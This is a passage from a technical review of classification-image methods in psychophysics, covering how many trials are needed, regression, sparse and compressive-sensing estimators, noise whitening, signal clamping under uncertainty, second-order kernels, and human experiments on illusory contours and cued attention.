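The last factor depends on how hard the task is. It peaks at 2/π (about 0.64) when d′ = 0 and is still 0.54 at 75% correct, but it drops to 0.34 at 90% and 0.07 at 99%. In an easy task the signal nearly always determines the answer, so the noise rarely changes it. Working near 75% correct requires only 18% more trials than working at chance, and it lets the observer see the signal regularly.

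A criterion that favors one answer also increases the number of trials needed. For the same precision, an observer who says "yes" on 16% of pure-noise trials needs about 45% more trials than one who says "yes" on half of them.

### How many trials

To turn S into a trial count, one needs a measure of how good the estimate is. The usual choice is r, the correlation between the estimated image and the true template. If the error variance at one pixel is the unit, the template contributes S to the squared length of the image and the errors at d pixels contribute d. Therefore

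r² ≈ S / (S + d)

For r = 0.9, S has to be about 4.3 times the number of pixels. An image of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of the standard handwritten-digit images in machine learning, has 784 pixels and needs an S of about 3,340. The trial counts for an unbiased observer are then:

| Correct answers | No internal noise | Internal noise equal to external noise |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 50% | 5,250 | 10,500 |
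| 75% | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 90% | 9,800 | 19,500 |
| 99% | 46,600 | 93,200 |

A rough image comes cheaply. In the most favourable case, r reaches 0.5 after about 410 trials, but reaching 0.99 takes about 61,000.

The number of trials needed also rises in proportion to the number of pixels. Many image-recognition networks take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels in three channels, or 150,528 values, which would require about a million trials even without internal noise. A person who answered every two seconds would need 560 hours. If the experimenter draws the noise in grey blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, only 784 independent values remain, and the number of trials falls back to 5,250. However, this removes all detail inside each block, so an observer who compared neighbouring pixels within blocks would seem to have no template.

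These counts assume a linear observer. A similar rule holds for other systems when the two answers are about equally common and the base image stays the same. In that rule, S is roughly n times the share of the variance in the answers that a linear prediction from the noise can explain. That share is 0.64 for a noiseless linear observer but could be far smaller for a strongly nonlinear network. If it were 1%, the colour input would need about 64 million trials before the estimate correlated at 0.9 with the network's true first-order kernel.

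### Mixed contrasts, repeated trials and confidence ratings

When an experiment presents the signal at more than one contrast, the best way to combine the data is to compute a classification image for each contrast and weight it by n · g(d′/2), using the n and d′ for that contrast alone. With equal numbers of trials, the image from an easy contrast with 99% correct answers gets about a twelfth of the weight of the image from a harder contrast with 75%.

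To measure internal noise, an experimenter can show each stimulus twice, as Ahumada proposed. If there is no signal and no bias, the proportion of pairs with matching answers is

a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ = σN²/(σN² + σZ²)

Solving for ρ gives sin(π(a − 1/2)), the middle factor in the formula for S. Agreement on 75% of pairs gives a ρ of 0.71, so internal noise multiplies the number of trials needed by 1.4. Agreement on 60% gives a ρ of 0.31 and multiplies it by 3.2. If there is a signal, the experimenter must also account for the proportion of correct answers, because a strong signal produces matching answers whatever the noise.

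People have internal noise, so the trial counts for a noiseless observer are a minimum for them. An experimenter has to measure ρ to tell how many more trials a given person needs.

Such measurements can be far off. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* (2018) reports 592 estimates of internal noise from different combinations of observer, task and signal strength, and only 439 fell in the plausible range of 1/5 to 5 times the external noise. Correcting for response bias changed the estimates little, so bias does not explain the implausible values. Large errors are likely because a small error in measured agreement can greatly change the estimate. With 100 pairs, the sampling error on the agreement rate a is about five percentage points, and a drop in agreement from 60% to 55% raises the estimated ratio of internal to external variance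 from 2.2 to 5.4.

Repeating trials also has a disadvantage, because the second showing adds no new noise field. Compared with the same number of trials with fresh noise, S is divided by 2a. At two-thirds agreement, this lowers S by a quarter, so it makes sense to repeat only some of the trials.

Confidence ratings provide more information per trial. A response of "A" or "B" indicates only which side of the criterion the decision variable fell on, while a rating also gives some indication of how far from the criterion it was. Suppose an observer near chance chooses among "surely A", "perhaps A", "perhaps B" and "surely B", using each a quarter of the time. The mean of the decision variable, in standard deviations, is 1.27 for "surely A" and 0.32 for "perhaps A". For an observer without internal noise, weighting the noise fields by these means raises S from 0.64n to 0.86n, a gain of 35%. Internal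 noise reduces both values of S by the same factor, so the percentage gain is unchanged.

The calculation assumes that confidence comes from the same decision variable as the answer, and that the boundaries between ratings stay fixed. *Forgetting in visual working memory* (2022) makes the same assumptions. In its model, the decision variable is a weighted sum of the squared differences between a remembered pattern and a test pattern, plus Gaussian internal noise, and the person gives the rating whose range contains it. If the boundaries drift during a session, or if confidence partly reflects mood or fatigue, the real gain will be less than 35%.

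### Regression in place of averaging

Averaging is simple, but regression can be more precise, even for a linear observer. The noise fields contain chance correlations, and if two pixels are often bright together, the average at each pixel includes part of the other's influence. Regression corrects for this by estimating all the weights jointly. In the 28 × 28 example with equal internal and external noise, ordinary least-squares regression reaches r = 0.9 after about 7,900 trials, compared with 10,500 for averaging. The advantage disappears when there are only slightly more trials than pixels, and with fewer trials than pixels the regression has no unique solution.

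Least squares treats the answers as if they were continuous measurements. A *generalised linear model* suits two-way choices better, since it predicts the probability of an answer:

P("A") = F(w · noise + b)

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and b takes one value for each signal. The computer searches for the w and b that make the recorded answers most probable. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* credits Knoblauch and Maloney with introducing this approach to classification images and calls it a major advance. *A Psychophysical Imaging Method Evidencing Auditory Cue Extraction during Speech Perception* (2015) used the logistic curve as F and applied the approach to 10,000 judgements per listener about which of two speech sounds they had heard. According to the paper, the model only identifies which variations in the sound affect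 the answers and does not simulate how the brain processes speech.

The model also works with non-Gaussian noise, as the binary example from the previous section shows. The observer there had the template (0.8, 0.6) and internal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging gave the second pixel 68% of the first pixel's weight, but the true figure was 75%. This observer answers "A" to 92% of (1, 1) fields and 58% of (1, −1) fields. The cumulative normal curve reaches these percentages at 1.4 and 0.2, so the weights add up to 1.4 and differ by 0.2, which makes them 0.8 and 0.6.

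The result depends on choosing the right curve. The logistic curve, a common default, would put the second weight at 77% of the first, so the error is small here. The result also assumes that one template drives the answers. If the observer switches between shifted templates, regression returns a blend of them, as averaging does, and with non-Gaussian noise the composition of that blend depends on the noise.

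### Smoothness and sparseness

Larger savings require an assumption about the template, most commonly that neighbouring weights are similar. The researcher can blur the finished image, or build smoothness into the fit with a *generalised additive model*, in which a smooth surface replaces the separate weights. Both methods use information from neighbouring pixels to estimate each weight. Replacing each pixel in a row by half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's cuts the error variance to 0.375 of its original value. If the template is broad and flat, the blur barely changes the template itself, so it is equivalent to having 2.7 times as many trials.

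The same blur distorts a template with fine detail. The bar observer in the first section had the template (0, −0.5, 1, −0.5, 0). After blurring, the expected image is (−0.125, 0, 0.25, 0, −0.125). The negative weights appear at the outer pixels, which the observer ignores, and the pixels that should have negative weights appear irrelevant. More trials would make the estimate less variable but would not correct this error.

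Another assumption is *sparseness*, which means that a few simple components are enough to build the template. The components might be smooth blobs or waves of different frequencies, and together they form a *basis*. Mineault, Barthelmé and Pack combined this idea with a generalised linear model in 2009. Their method looks for the component strengths s that minimise

(misfit to the answers) + λ · (sum of the absolute values of s)

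The second term penalizes the strength of the components, and λ controls how severely. The penalty sets weak components to exactly zero and shrinks the others. *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*, by Roop and colleagues, reports that this approach needs about 80% fewer trials. The estimate is biased towards templates that the basis can express with few components. With a basis of smooth blobs, a finely textured template would lose its detail, and a real but faint feature would be removed along with the noise.

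The choice of prior can change scientific conclusions as well as the appearance of an image. *A Generalized Linear Model for Estimating Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* (2011) compared a sparse generalised linear model with a conventional form of reverse correlation, corrected for correlations in the sounds, on 169 neurons in the auditory midbrain. The sparse model predicted responses to new sounds better, even when they were of a different class from those used in the fit. The two methods' estimates differed mainly in bandwidth, that is, in how wide a range of frequencies excites a neuron and over how long a time. The sparse model's filters also changed significantly less between birdsong and noise. A difference in bandwidth between two studies may therefore come from their estimators. Better prediction on new data is a good reason to prefer the sparse model, but it doesn't guarantee that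 every feature of the filter is correct.

### Compressive sensing

*Compressive sensing* is a family of signal-processing methods for recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. Roop and colleagues chose a version designed for yes/no answers that needs no iterative search. They calculate the ordinary classification image, rewrite it as a sum of two-dimensional cosine waves, set all but the γ largest coefficients to zero, and convert the result back to pixels.

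An image of 50 × 50 pixels has 2,500 such coefficients, and the random error spreads evenly over all of them. If 64 coefficients carry nearly the whole template, discarding the others removes 97% of the error and very little of the template. Picking the right 64 is difficult because, with few trials, some of the largest coefficients will be large by chance.

In simulations with a letter S as the template and binary noise as the stimulus, compressive sensing recovered the letter from 1,000 trials about as accurately as averaging did from 10,000, hence the claim that it saves up to 90% of trials. That simulated observer had no internal noise. When Roop and colleagues added internal noise, compressive sensing still beat averaging, but the sparse generalised linear model got worse. They set γ to 64 after testing a range of values on eight further simulated data sets per condition. A researcher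 with only 1,000 real trials would have to choose γ from those same trials, so the practical saving is probably below 90%.

The evidence from people is more modest. Roop and colleagues reanalysed the answers of five people who had each judged whether about 10,500 images of pure noise contained a face. They estimated each person's template from four fifths of the trials and used it to predict the rest. For all five people, compressive sensing predicted better than both averaging and the sparse model. The largest improvement over averaging was from 56% to 61%, where guessing scores 50%. These estimates used thousands of trials per person, so the improvement doesn't show that a tenth of the trials would have been enough.

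The new images were smooth, symmetric and more face-like. Roop and colleagues argue that these properties come from the data and that the method doesn't enforce them. The data do select the waves, but the procedure kept only 16 to 64 coefficients for each person, and every cosine wave in the basis is either symmetric or antisymmetric about the midline. A handful of low-frequency waves will look smooth whatever the observer did, and may easily look symmetric. The method recovers sharp local features least well, because a single dot spreads over the whole set of coefficients. When the simulated template was a dot, the sparse generalised linear model did better.

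### Whitening the stimuli

One alternative makes no assumption about the template and changes the noise instead. Compton, Roop and colleagues (2022), in *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation*, generate all the noise fields before the experiment and then adjust the whole set to remove the small chance correlations that any finite sample of white noise contains. Previously, whitening meant undoing correlations that the experimenter had put into the noise.

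The adjustment is meant to make the images uncorrelated with one another, which isn't fully possible when there are more images than pixels. With 5,000 images of 2,500 pixels, for instance, it instead makes the *pixels* almost exactly uncorrelated across the set, so the average at one pixel no longer includes the influence of another.

Compton and colleagues simulated an observer looking for a letter S. With 5,000 whitened images, the estimate reached a correlation of 0.89 with the template. With ordinary noise, this took 40,000 images. They found that whitening helped most when the number of images was similar to the number of pixels.

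Two features of the comparison make this figure hard to carry over to a laboratory. The analysis of the ordinary noise used simple averaging, and regression would have removed much of the same error after the experiment. The benefit also depends on internal noise, which whitening can't reduce. For 2,500 pixels and r = 0.89, with a template whose weights sum to zero, the theory of the linear observer gives approximately these trial counts:

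| Method | No internal noise | Internal noise equal to external noise |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, ordinary noise | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Regression, ordinary noise | 8,000 | 23,000 |
| Averaging, whitened noise | 5,500 | 20,000 |

If internal noise equals external noise, whitening requires about a third fewer trials than averaging and about a tenth fewer than regression.

The count of 40,000 is also well above the 15,000 in the table. Overall brightness may explain the gap. The whitening procedure subtracts each image's mean brightness, which is left in ordinary noise. If the weights of the S template don't sum to zero, random changes in overall brightness affect the simulated answers to ordinary noise, but measuring that part of the template doesn't raise the correlation r.

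Whitening does not favour any particular shape of template, but it gives every adjusted image the same mean brightness, so the experiment can't show whether an observer responds to overall brightness. The experimenter also has to fix the number of trials in advance, because the correlations cancel only over the complete set.

### Noise that resembles the stimulus

Many studies of face perception save trials by adding noise to a picture of a neutral face instead of a blank field. Every stimulus then looks like a face, and the noise only has to make it look, for example, more or less trustworthy. Compton and colleagues point out that this assumes the template resembles the starting picture. By Stein's lemma, the estimated template describes the observer's behaviour around that one face.

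Duwell and Greenberg (2025), in *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation*, go further and make the noise from the task's images. Their algorithm cuts pieces of varying size from the images and combines them into noise with a similar mix of coarse and fine detail. They tested it on simulated observers in three tasks: judging the tilt of a striped patch with 2 stripes per image, doing the same with 17 stripes, and telling smiling faces from neutral ones. They compared noise tailored to the task, noise tailored to the other two tasks, and white noise, running each configuration 50 times with 1,000, 5,000 or 9,000 trials.

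Tailored noise gave the best images in all three tasks, and the images were interpretable within 1,000 trials, compared with the 5,000 to 10,000 that Duwell and Greenberg say are usually needed. The formula for S helps explain this. Most of the contrast in white noise goes into patterns that don't affect the template's response. Noise concentrated on relevant patterns contributes more to the decision variable, so σN rises relative to σZ, and there are fewer independent values to estimate. However, no one has yet tested the method with human observers, and interpretability is a looser standard than a correlation of 0.9.

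Using tailored noise means assuming that observers use the kinds of detail present in the task's images. Duwell and Greenberg found that the frequency content of the noise affected which features stood out in the classification image, and described the noise as a possible filter on what the experiment can resolve. Without the correction for correlated noise, features that are strong in the noise look too important, and the correction fails where the noise has almost no variance. If noise made from the 17-stripe patches contains almost no coarse variation, an observer who also relied on broad light and dark areas would produce the same classification image as one who ignored them.

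## Simulations of observers whose filters are known

A simulated observer is a program whose template the researcher wrote, so the researcher can compare its classification image with the template and measure the error directly. This can't be done with people, because their templates can't be observed independently. A million simulated trials make the random part of the error negligible, leaving only bias. The researcher can also switch off internal noise, which is impossible with people. Neri (2010), in *Visual detection under uncertainty*, left internal noise out of the published simulations so that no one could attribute a missing feature to too much noise.

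Simulation is more useful when the observer departs from the linear model in a known way, such as through intrinsic uncertainty, because simulating a linear observer only confirms the proofs.

### An observer with five templates

Suppose a bar always appears in the middle of the screen, but the observer monitors five positions that don't overlap. The observer uses the same template to compute a weighted sum at each position, and answers "yes" if the largest sum exceeds the criterion. The template is scaled so that the external noise gives each sum a standard deviation of 1, and there is no internal noise.

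Suppose the criterion is set so that the observer answers "yes" on half of the trials without a bar. On trials without a bar, the mean noise for "yes" answers minus the mean noise for "no" answers has a strength of 1.60 along the template of an observer with only one. For the observer with five templates, this difference has a strength of 0.48 at each of the five positions. The classification image therefore shows five faint bars, each 30% as strong as the single bar. Making one of them as clear as the single bar would take about eleven times as many trials.

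Now let the bar add 3 to the middle sum when it is present, and set the criterion at 1.5. The mean noise along each template is then:

| Trials | Share of trials with that stimulus | Middle position | Each other position |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 29% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Correct rejections | 71% | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Hits | 95% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Misses | 5% | −1.94 | −0.14 |

A miss requires all five sums to stay below 1.5. The four sums without the bar are usually that low, so the noise at those positions is almost the same on misses as on trials in general. The middle sum starts at 3, so the noise must lower it by more than 1.5. The average noise on misses is therefore a dark bar in the middle, 14 times as strong as the traces at the other positions.

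The usual method loses part of this advantage. It adds the averages for hits and false alarms and subtracts those for misses and correct rejections, which gives 2.52 in the middle and 0.62 elsewhere. The unwanted copies are therefore about a quarter as strong as the bar, and most of their strength comes from the trials without a bar.

The signal has to be strong for this to work. If the bar adds only 1 to the middle sum, the dark bar on misses is less than four times as strong as the traces. But a strong signal also makes errors rare. In 4,000 trials, half of them with the strong bar, this observer would miss it only about 100 times. Those misses are still enough to measure the mean noise along each template to within about 0.1, so the middle bar would be obvious and the other four barely detectable.

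### Signal clamping

Tjan and Nandy (2006), in *Classification images with uncertainty*, based a method on this effect. They called it signal clamping because a strong signal makes the observer's answer depend on the template that matches it. The experimenter presents the signal at fairly high contrast, averages the noise separately for each combination of signal and answer, and estimates the template from the error trials. If the signal changes position from trial to trial, the experimenter shifts each noise field to line the signals up before averaging.

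Suppose the task is to tell an "o" from an "x", and the observer calls an "o" an "x". For this error to occur, the noise must hide the "o" where it appeared, which leaves a clear negative image of the "o" template at that position. The noise must also look like an "x" at any one of the positions the observer monitors, which adds a faint haze of overlapping "x" templates. The haze hides the shape of the "x" template, but its width shows how far the observer's uncertainty extends. Tjan and Nandy derived both components for an observer that takes the maximum, and reproduced them in simulations. Their experiments on people also showed that a strong signal limits the effect of uncertainty on the image. According to *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, the method worked well in various tasks with two classes of stimuli.

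Neri later varied observers' uncertainty about the target's position. On each trial, ten people saw two brief displays of 27 vertical bars with random brightness and chose the display in which one bar, the target, had extra brightness. Red markers showed the 1, 3, 9 or 27 positions where the target could appear. When the position was fixed, the ordinary classification image had a sharp peak with dark flanks. With 27 possible positions, it spread across the whole display and was about a tenth as strong. When Neri aligned the noise fields by target position and used only the displays that contained the target, the image had a sharp peak at every level of uncertainty.

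To find which positions people monitored, Neri took the clamped image as the filter and calculated what spread of positions would produce the broader image in the intervals without the target. The spread grew with the marked range, from a standard deviation of about 0.07 degrees of visual angle for a fixed target to about 0.7 degrees for 27 positions. The full range was about 4 degrees wide, so people gave little weight to its outer edges.

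A clamped image can still have the wrong shape. Neri found that it often resembles the filter's *autocorrelation*, which measures how well the filter matches shifted copies of itself, more than the filter. Suppose every copy of a filter has weights of 1 and 0.8 on two neighbouring pixels, and the signal is a single bright pixel. The copy with its first weight on the signal responds with 1 and the copy with its second weight there responds with 0.8, so both often give the largest response. If each does so in proportion to its response, adding the copies in that proportion gives weights of 0.8, 1.64 and 0.8, and the image looks symmetric although the filter is not. With a stronger signal, the better-matching copy gives the largest response more often, but there are fewer errors to average. The distortion is less of a problem when the filter is symmetric with one main peak, as it appeared to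 be in Neri's bar task.

### When uncertainty leaves no image

The *phase* of a striped pattern specifies where its light and dark stripes fall. Shifting the pattern by half a cycle swaps light and dark, so if an observer monitors all phases equally, every template has a partner with the opposite sign. As with the squared filter, the average on trials without a signal is then blank, however many trials there are.

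Signal clamping can recover the template in this case too. One such observer has four templates at quarter-cycle steps. The signal again adds 3 to the matching template's sum, and the criterion is 1.5. On misses, the mean noise is −1.94 along the matching template and zero along the template a quarter of a cycle away.

For fine patterns, even a small uncertainty about position amounts to a large uncertainty about phase. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, asked two people whether a clearly visible striped patch lay to the left or right of the centre of a circle. Their answers gave an estimated standard deviation of 3.4 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) for their uncertainty about position, assuming it follows a normal distribution. People detected a faint patch more easily the more the background resembled it, light on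 light and dark on dark. A template model without uncertainty predicted a U-shaped relation instead, but with the measured uncertainty it reproduced the human pattern.

The patch had four cycles per degree, so one cycle was 15 arcminutes wide and the position uncertainty was nearly a quarter of a cycle. Averaging copies of the pattern over that range of positions would leave about 36% of its contrast. At eight cycles per degree, the same averaging would leave about 2%, and the classification image would probably be blank even for someone who saw the pattern well.

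The power-spectrum analysis in *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* is another way to keep a wave and its shifted copies from cancelling, because they all have the same power at each frequency. The resulting image shows which frequencies and orientations matter, but not where the light and dark stripes of the template lie.

### Several templates for one category

An observer may also use several templates because a category has several members. In *Visual noise reveals category representations*, Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin showed people a faint white square at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right of a noisy display, and asked whether it was at the top or the bottom. One observer could use a single averaged template per category, with both top squares light for "top". Another could use a separate template for each position and add up the evidence within each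 category. The first corresponds roughly to prototype theories in psychology, in which people remember a category's average, and the second to exemplar theories, in which they remember individual members.

The usual classification image can't distinguish these observers, because in both cases it shows two light squares above two dark ones. Gold and colleagues therefore averaged the noise separately for each of the eight combinations of signal and answer. They simulated 16,000 trials for each observer. For the observer with one averaged template, noise on the left and right had equal influence wherever the signal was. For the observer with separate templates, noise at the signal's position had about 2.5 times as much influence as noise at the other position in the same category.

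This difference arises from the way the second observer adds evidence. If *a* and *b* are the evidence for a square at the top left and top right, the total evidence for "top" is

log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

A small increase in *a* raises the total by eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ) times that increase. This fraction is one half when *a* and *b* are equal. If a signal at the top left then raises *a* by 1, the fraction rises to 73% and the fraction for the top right falls to 27%, so the top left has 2.7 times as much influence on the total.

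The ratio for four people, who each completed 4,000 trials, was nearly identical to that of the observer with separate templates. The two simulated observers strongly predicted opposite answers on only 135 of the human trials, and on 113 of these the person's answer matched the separate templates. Gold and colleagues then asked three people to judge whether stripes, tilted left or right at random, were wide or narrow. The images again depended on which member of the category was present, but the trial-by-trial evidence was much weaker, with separate templates predicting the answers only slightly better than averaged ones. A much wider range of frequencies and orientations also influenced the answers in the simulation than in people.

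Gold and colleagues conclude that any adequate model of these people needs more than one template per category. That conclusion is too strong. If *c* and *d* are the evidence for the two bottom positions, the observer with separate templates answers "top" when

eᵃ + eᵇ − eᶜ − eᵈ > 0

This description also fits an observer that exaggerates strong evidence at each position and then applies one template with weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The two descriptions predict the same answer on every trial, so no classification image can distinguish them. The results do rule out an observer that applies one averaged template directly to the stimulus.

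### Second-order kernels

A first-order kernel uses only the mean of the noise. In 2002 Neri and Heeger used noise to isolate nonlinear mechanisms by which people detect a target, work that Simoncelli, in *Seeing patterns in the noise*, described as a step beyond linear characterisation. Neri (2004), in *Estimation of nonlinear psychophysical kernels*, then examined when the covariance of the noise reveals such mechanisms correctly. The calculation follows the recipe for a classification image, with covariance matrices in place of means:

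second-order kernel = (covariance on hits + covariance on false alarms) − (covariance on misses + covariance on correct rejections)

In a two-interval task, the covariance difference becomes the covariance of the noise in the intervals the observer chose minus the covariance in those the observer rejected, with separate averages for intervals with and without the target. In a yes/no task, a positive entry means that a pixel's variance, or the covariance of two pixels, was larger when the observer answered "yes".

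An *energy detector* squares the output of its filter, which leaves the first-order kernel blank when there is no signal. Let the filter be (0.8, −0.6, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 at each pixel, no signal, and a criterion that gives "yes" on half the trials. The second-order kernel is then:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1.10 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | −0.82 | 0.62 | 0 |
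| Pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two pixels vary more on "yes" trials, and they tend to vary in opposite directions. To recover the filter, the researcher calculates the matrix's *eigenvectors*, the directions in which it stretches vectors without turning them. The only eigenvector with a non-zero stretch is (0.8, −0.6, 0), up to sign.

Many neurons in the visual cortex, called complex cells, behave more like a pair of energy detectors a quarter of a cycle apart. Zhang and colleagues include such a pair in one of their models. For a pair of wave-shaped filters, the second-order kernel depends only on the distance between pixels. It is positive for pixels a whole cycle apart and negative for pixels half a cycle apart. The kernel has two eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues, and any rotation of the pair fits equally well. *Graphics Processing Unit-Accelerated Code for Computing Second-Order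 Wiener Kernels and Spike-Triggered Covariance* explains that eigenvectors identify the space that contains the possible filters, but not which filters in that space the system uses.

The second-order kernel can also distinguish the observer with five templates from a linear observer whose single template covers all five positions. On trials without a signal, where both observers answer "yes" half the time, each observer's first-order kernel has five equal bars. The linear observer's second-order kernel is blank, while the five-template observer's has a value of 0.55 along each template and −0.12 between any two, because one strong match is enough for a "yes" even if the other templates match poorly.

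A second-order kernel for images of 65 × 65 pixels has almost 18 million entries. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, judged this too many to estimate and used only the diagonal for such images.

### False structure from a biased criterion

Neri proved in 2004 that the second-order kernel of a linear observer contains no structure on average if the criterion is unbiased. With a biased criterion, the kernel can contain structure even though the observer doesn't combine pixels nonlinearly.

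In this example, the observer uses the linear template (0.8, 0.6, 0) without internal noise, and no signal is shown. If the criterion is zero, the weighted sum has a variance of 0.36 on both "yes" and "no" trials, so the second-order kernel is zero. If the criterion is 1, the observer answers "yes" on 16% of trials. The variance is then 0.20 on "yes" trials, where the sum must exceed 1, and 0.63 on "no" trials. The second-order kernel's entries are −0.28 for the first pixel, −0.16 for the second, and −0.21 for the pair. Eigenvector analysis would return the template with a negative eigenvalue, as though the observer had a nonlinear filter that suppressed "yes" answers.

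This false structure is predictable, since each entry is a fixed multiple of the product of two template weights. An experimenter can therefore simulate a linear observer with the measured template and bias, and compare its second-order kernel with the real observer's. Two-interval designs help reduce the false structure because people usually have little preference for either interval. In Neri's 2010 experiment, the bias was very small even where it was statistically detectable.

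### A nonlinearity before the template

The second-order kernels from that experiment don't fit an observer that takes the maximum of several templates. If one of these templates has a negative weight on a pixel, the pixel's variance still rises on "yes" trials, because the rise depends on the square of the weight. The diagonal of the kernel should therefore contain no negative values. Neri derived this prediction and confirmed it with simulations of 10,000 trials, repeated 100 times. But in people, the diagonal had a positive peak with negative flanks when the target could appear in one or three positions.

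Neri proposes instead that a nonlinearity acts on each bar before the template does. Suppose the observer first replaces each noise value n with n + n²/4, which exaggerates bright bars and softens dark ones, and then applies the weights w:

response = w₁(n₁ + n₁²/4) + w₂(n₂ + n₂²/4) + …

Large fluctuations in either direction make n² large. They raise the response where the weight is positive and lower it where the weight is negative, so the diagonal has the same shape as the first-order kernel, including its negative flanks. In people, the diagonal and the first-order kernel were strongly correlated across the bars at all but the largest level of uncertainty.

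A badly calibrated monitor could cause the same nonlinearity by making bright bars too bright. To check this, Neri asked six of the observers to detect a dark bar instead, which should reverse the sign of their template. A monitor fault would stay the same, so both kernels would reverse. If the nonlinearity belonged to the observer and exaggerated whatever the task required, it would now favour dark bars and only the first-order kernel would reverse, which is what Neri found.

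### Gain control and the limits of linearity tests

*Dynamic Reweighting of Auditory Modulation Filters* notes that, for a linear observer, noise from trials with and without the target gives the same first-order kernel. Experimenters can test for linearity by comparing these two first-order kernels and checking whether the second-order kernel is blank. The observer with five templates fails both tests. In Neri's 2015 study, some people passed both, but so did a simulated nonlinear observer.

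Ten people detected a small patch of vertical stripes in four kinds of noise: random pixels, random vertical bars, random mixtures of orientations, and random mixtures of stripe widths. Both tests were consistent with a linear observer within each kind of noise, but no single linear template could explain all four results. The classification image from pixel noise contained only vertical structure, whereas with orientation noise, people appeared to give horizontal stripes a negative weight about as large as the positive weight they gave vertical ones.

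A model with *gain control*, in which other activity turns a response up or down, reproduced all of the results. If v is the stimulus's match with the vertical pattern and h is its match with the horizontal one, the model's response is

v / √(v² + h²)

The model's only linear template is vertical, and the horizontal pattern affects only the divisor. Stein's lemma explains why horizontal stripes still appear in the kernel from orientation noise but not in the one from pixel noise. The orientation noise always included some positive contrast at every orientation. Around an image with v = h = 1, the response rises by 0.35 per unit of v and falls by 0.35 per unit of h, so the kernel has a peak at vertical and an equal trough at horizontal. In pixel noise, h is positive as often as negative. Increasing h lowers the response when h is positive and raises it when h is negative, so the average weight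 on h is zero.

So if the kernel is read as a template, its negative weight on horizontal stripes is false structure, although it correctly describes how the model responds to that noise. The two linearity tests did not detect the model's nonlinearity. They did detect that of another simulated observer, which subtracted h² from v², so they have some power, but passing them doesn't prove that an observer is linear. A person may also be close to linear only under some conditions. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* reports that people were surprisingly linear at high contrast and markedly nonlinear at low contrast.

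### From a simulated observer to a real one

Even if a simulated mechanism produces the same kernel as a person, the person may use a different mechanism. Neri's 2010 results count against only the particular maximum models he tested, in one simple task, and the alternative he proposed is only an abstract description. The expansive nonlinearity that best matched people's answers was stronger when the target's position was uncertain. Neri points out that this would be odd if the nonlinearity were a fixed property of the retina, the most obvious place for such an early stage.

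Researchers can also fit the filters of a nonlinear model to the recorded answers, an approach that Neri considered in 2004 alongside second-order kernels. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* uses this approach for boundaries between textures, which people may see even when average brightness is the same on both sides. The researcher still has to choose the model's structure, and a model with the wrong structure may still predict answers well. In Neri's bar task, at three of the four levels of uncertainty, the ideal observer agreed with people's answers more often than people agreed with their own answers on a second showing, but its simulated kernels lacked the negative flanks of the human kernels.

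## Experiments on human observers with white noise

A person's template is unknown, so experimenters usually compare the classification image with the ideal observer's template. In Ahumada's vernier task, where only the right line moved, the ideal template has a light row just above a dark row on the right and no weight on the left. Someone who judges alignment by comparing the two lines would also give weight to the left one. That weight would make them less efficient than the ideal observer, but the experimenter could use it to infer how they do the task.

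### Weight where the stimulus is blank

A Kanizsa square consists of four dark disks with notches that mark the corners of a square. Most people see the square's edges continue between the disks, although the screen is uniform there. In *Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours*, Gold, Murray and colleagues (2000) asked people to distinguish two such squares in noise. Turning the disks slightly made one square look fat and the other thin.

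The ideal template has weight only at the notches, where the two stimuli differ. People's classification images also contained contours in the gaps. Their classification images showed the same effect for occluded contours, which people perceive as continuing behind another object.

Using the gaps makes people less efficient. Suppose the stimuli differ at 60 pixels, and a person gives equally large weights to those pixels and to 40 pixels in the gaps. The squared correlation between this template and the ideal one is 0.6, so the person's efficiency can't exceed 60% even without internal noise.

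The images show that noise in the gaps changed people's answers. Gold and colleagues infer that people recognise objects using contours that the visual system fills in, and call the result the first direct evidence of this. Uncertainty about position is unlikely to explain the result, since it would spread the weight only a little beyond the notches. A deliberate strategy is harder to rule out. Guttman and Kellman (2004) point out that people judging the position of a dot near such a contour might use the visible edges as spatial cues, without filling anything in, and still arrive at a very similar "completed" shape.

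As a control, Murray, Gold and colleagues (2001), in *Perceptually interpolated contours in shape discrimination*, replaced the disks with four L shapes facing inwards, which people group into a square without seeing illusory edges. With these shapes, people did not use the whole sides of the square. Grouping the corners is therefore not enough to make people give weight to the gaps, which favours the explanation based on perceived contours. The result doesn't rule out a strategy that people adopt only when the visible edges point strongly across the gap.

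### Attention to a cued location

If a cue tells people where a target will probably appear, they detect it more often there than elsewhere. One explanation is that attention improves the template at the cued location. Another is that people use the same template everywhere but give more weight to evidence from the cued location. Eckstein, Shimozaki and Abbey (2002) used classification images to test these explanations in *The footprints of visual attention in the Posner cueing paradigm*.

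Four people looked at a central cross while two soft-edged blobs appeared in white Gaussian noise, one on each side. On half of the trials one blob, the target, was slightly brighter than usual, and the person had to say whether a target was present. A square appeared around one location for 150 milliseconds before the blobs, and on trials with a target it marked the correct location 80% of the time. The blobs appeared for only 50 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement to the cued location. Each person completed 12,500 trials.

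The ideal observer for this task computes a likelihood ratio at each location, which measures how much more probable the evidence there is with a target than without one. It answers "yes" when

0.8 · (ratio at cued location) + 0.2 · (ratio at uncued location) > criterion

This observer detects more targets at the cued location although it processes both locations equally well. It also combines two templates nonlinearly, so the usual proof doesn't apply. Eckstein and colleagues therefore averaged only the noise from false-alarm trials, about 1,200 to 1,700 noise fields per person. They checked by simulation that this recovered the shape of each template.

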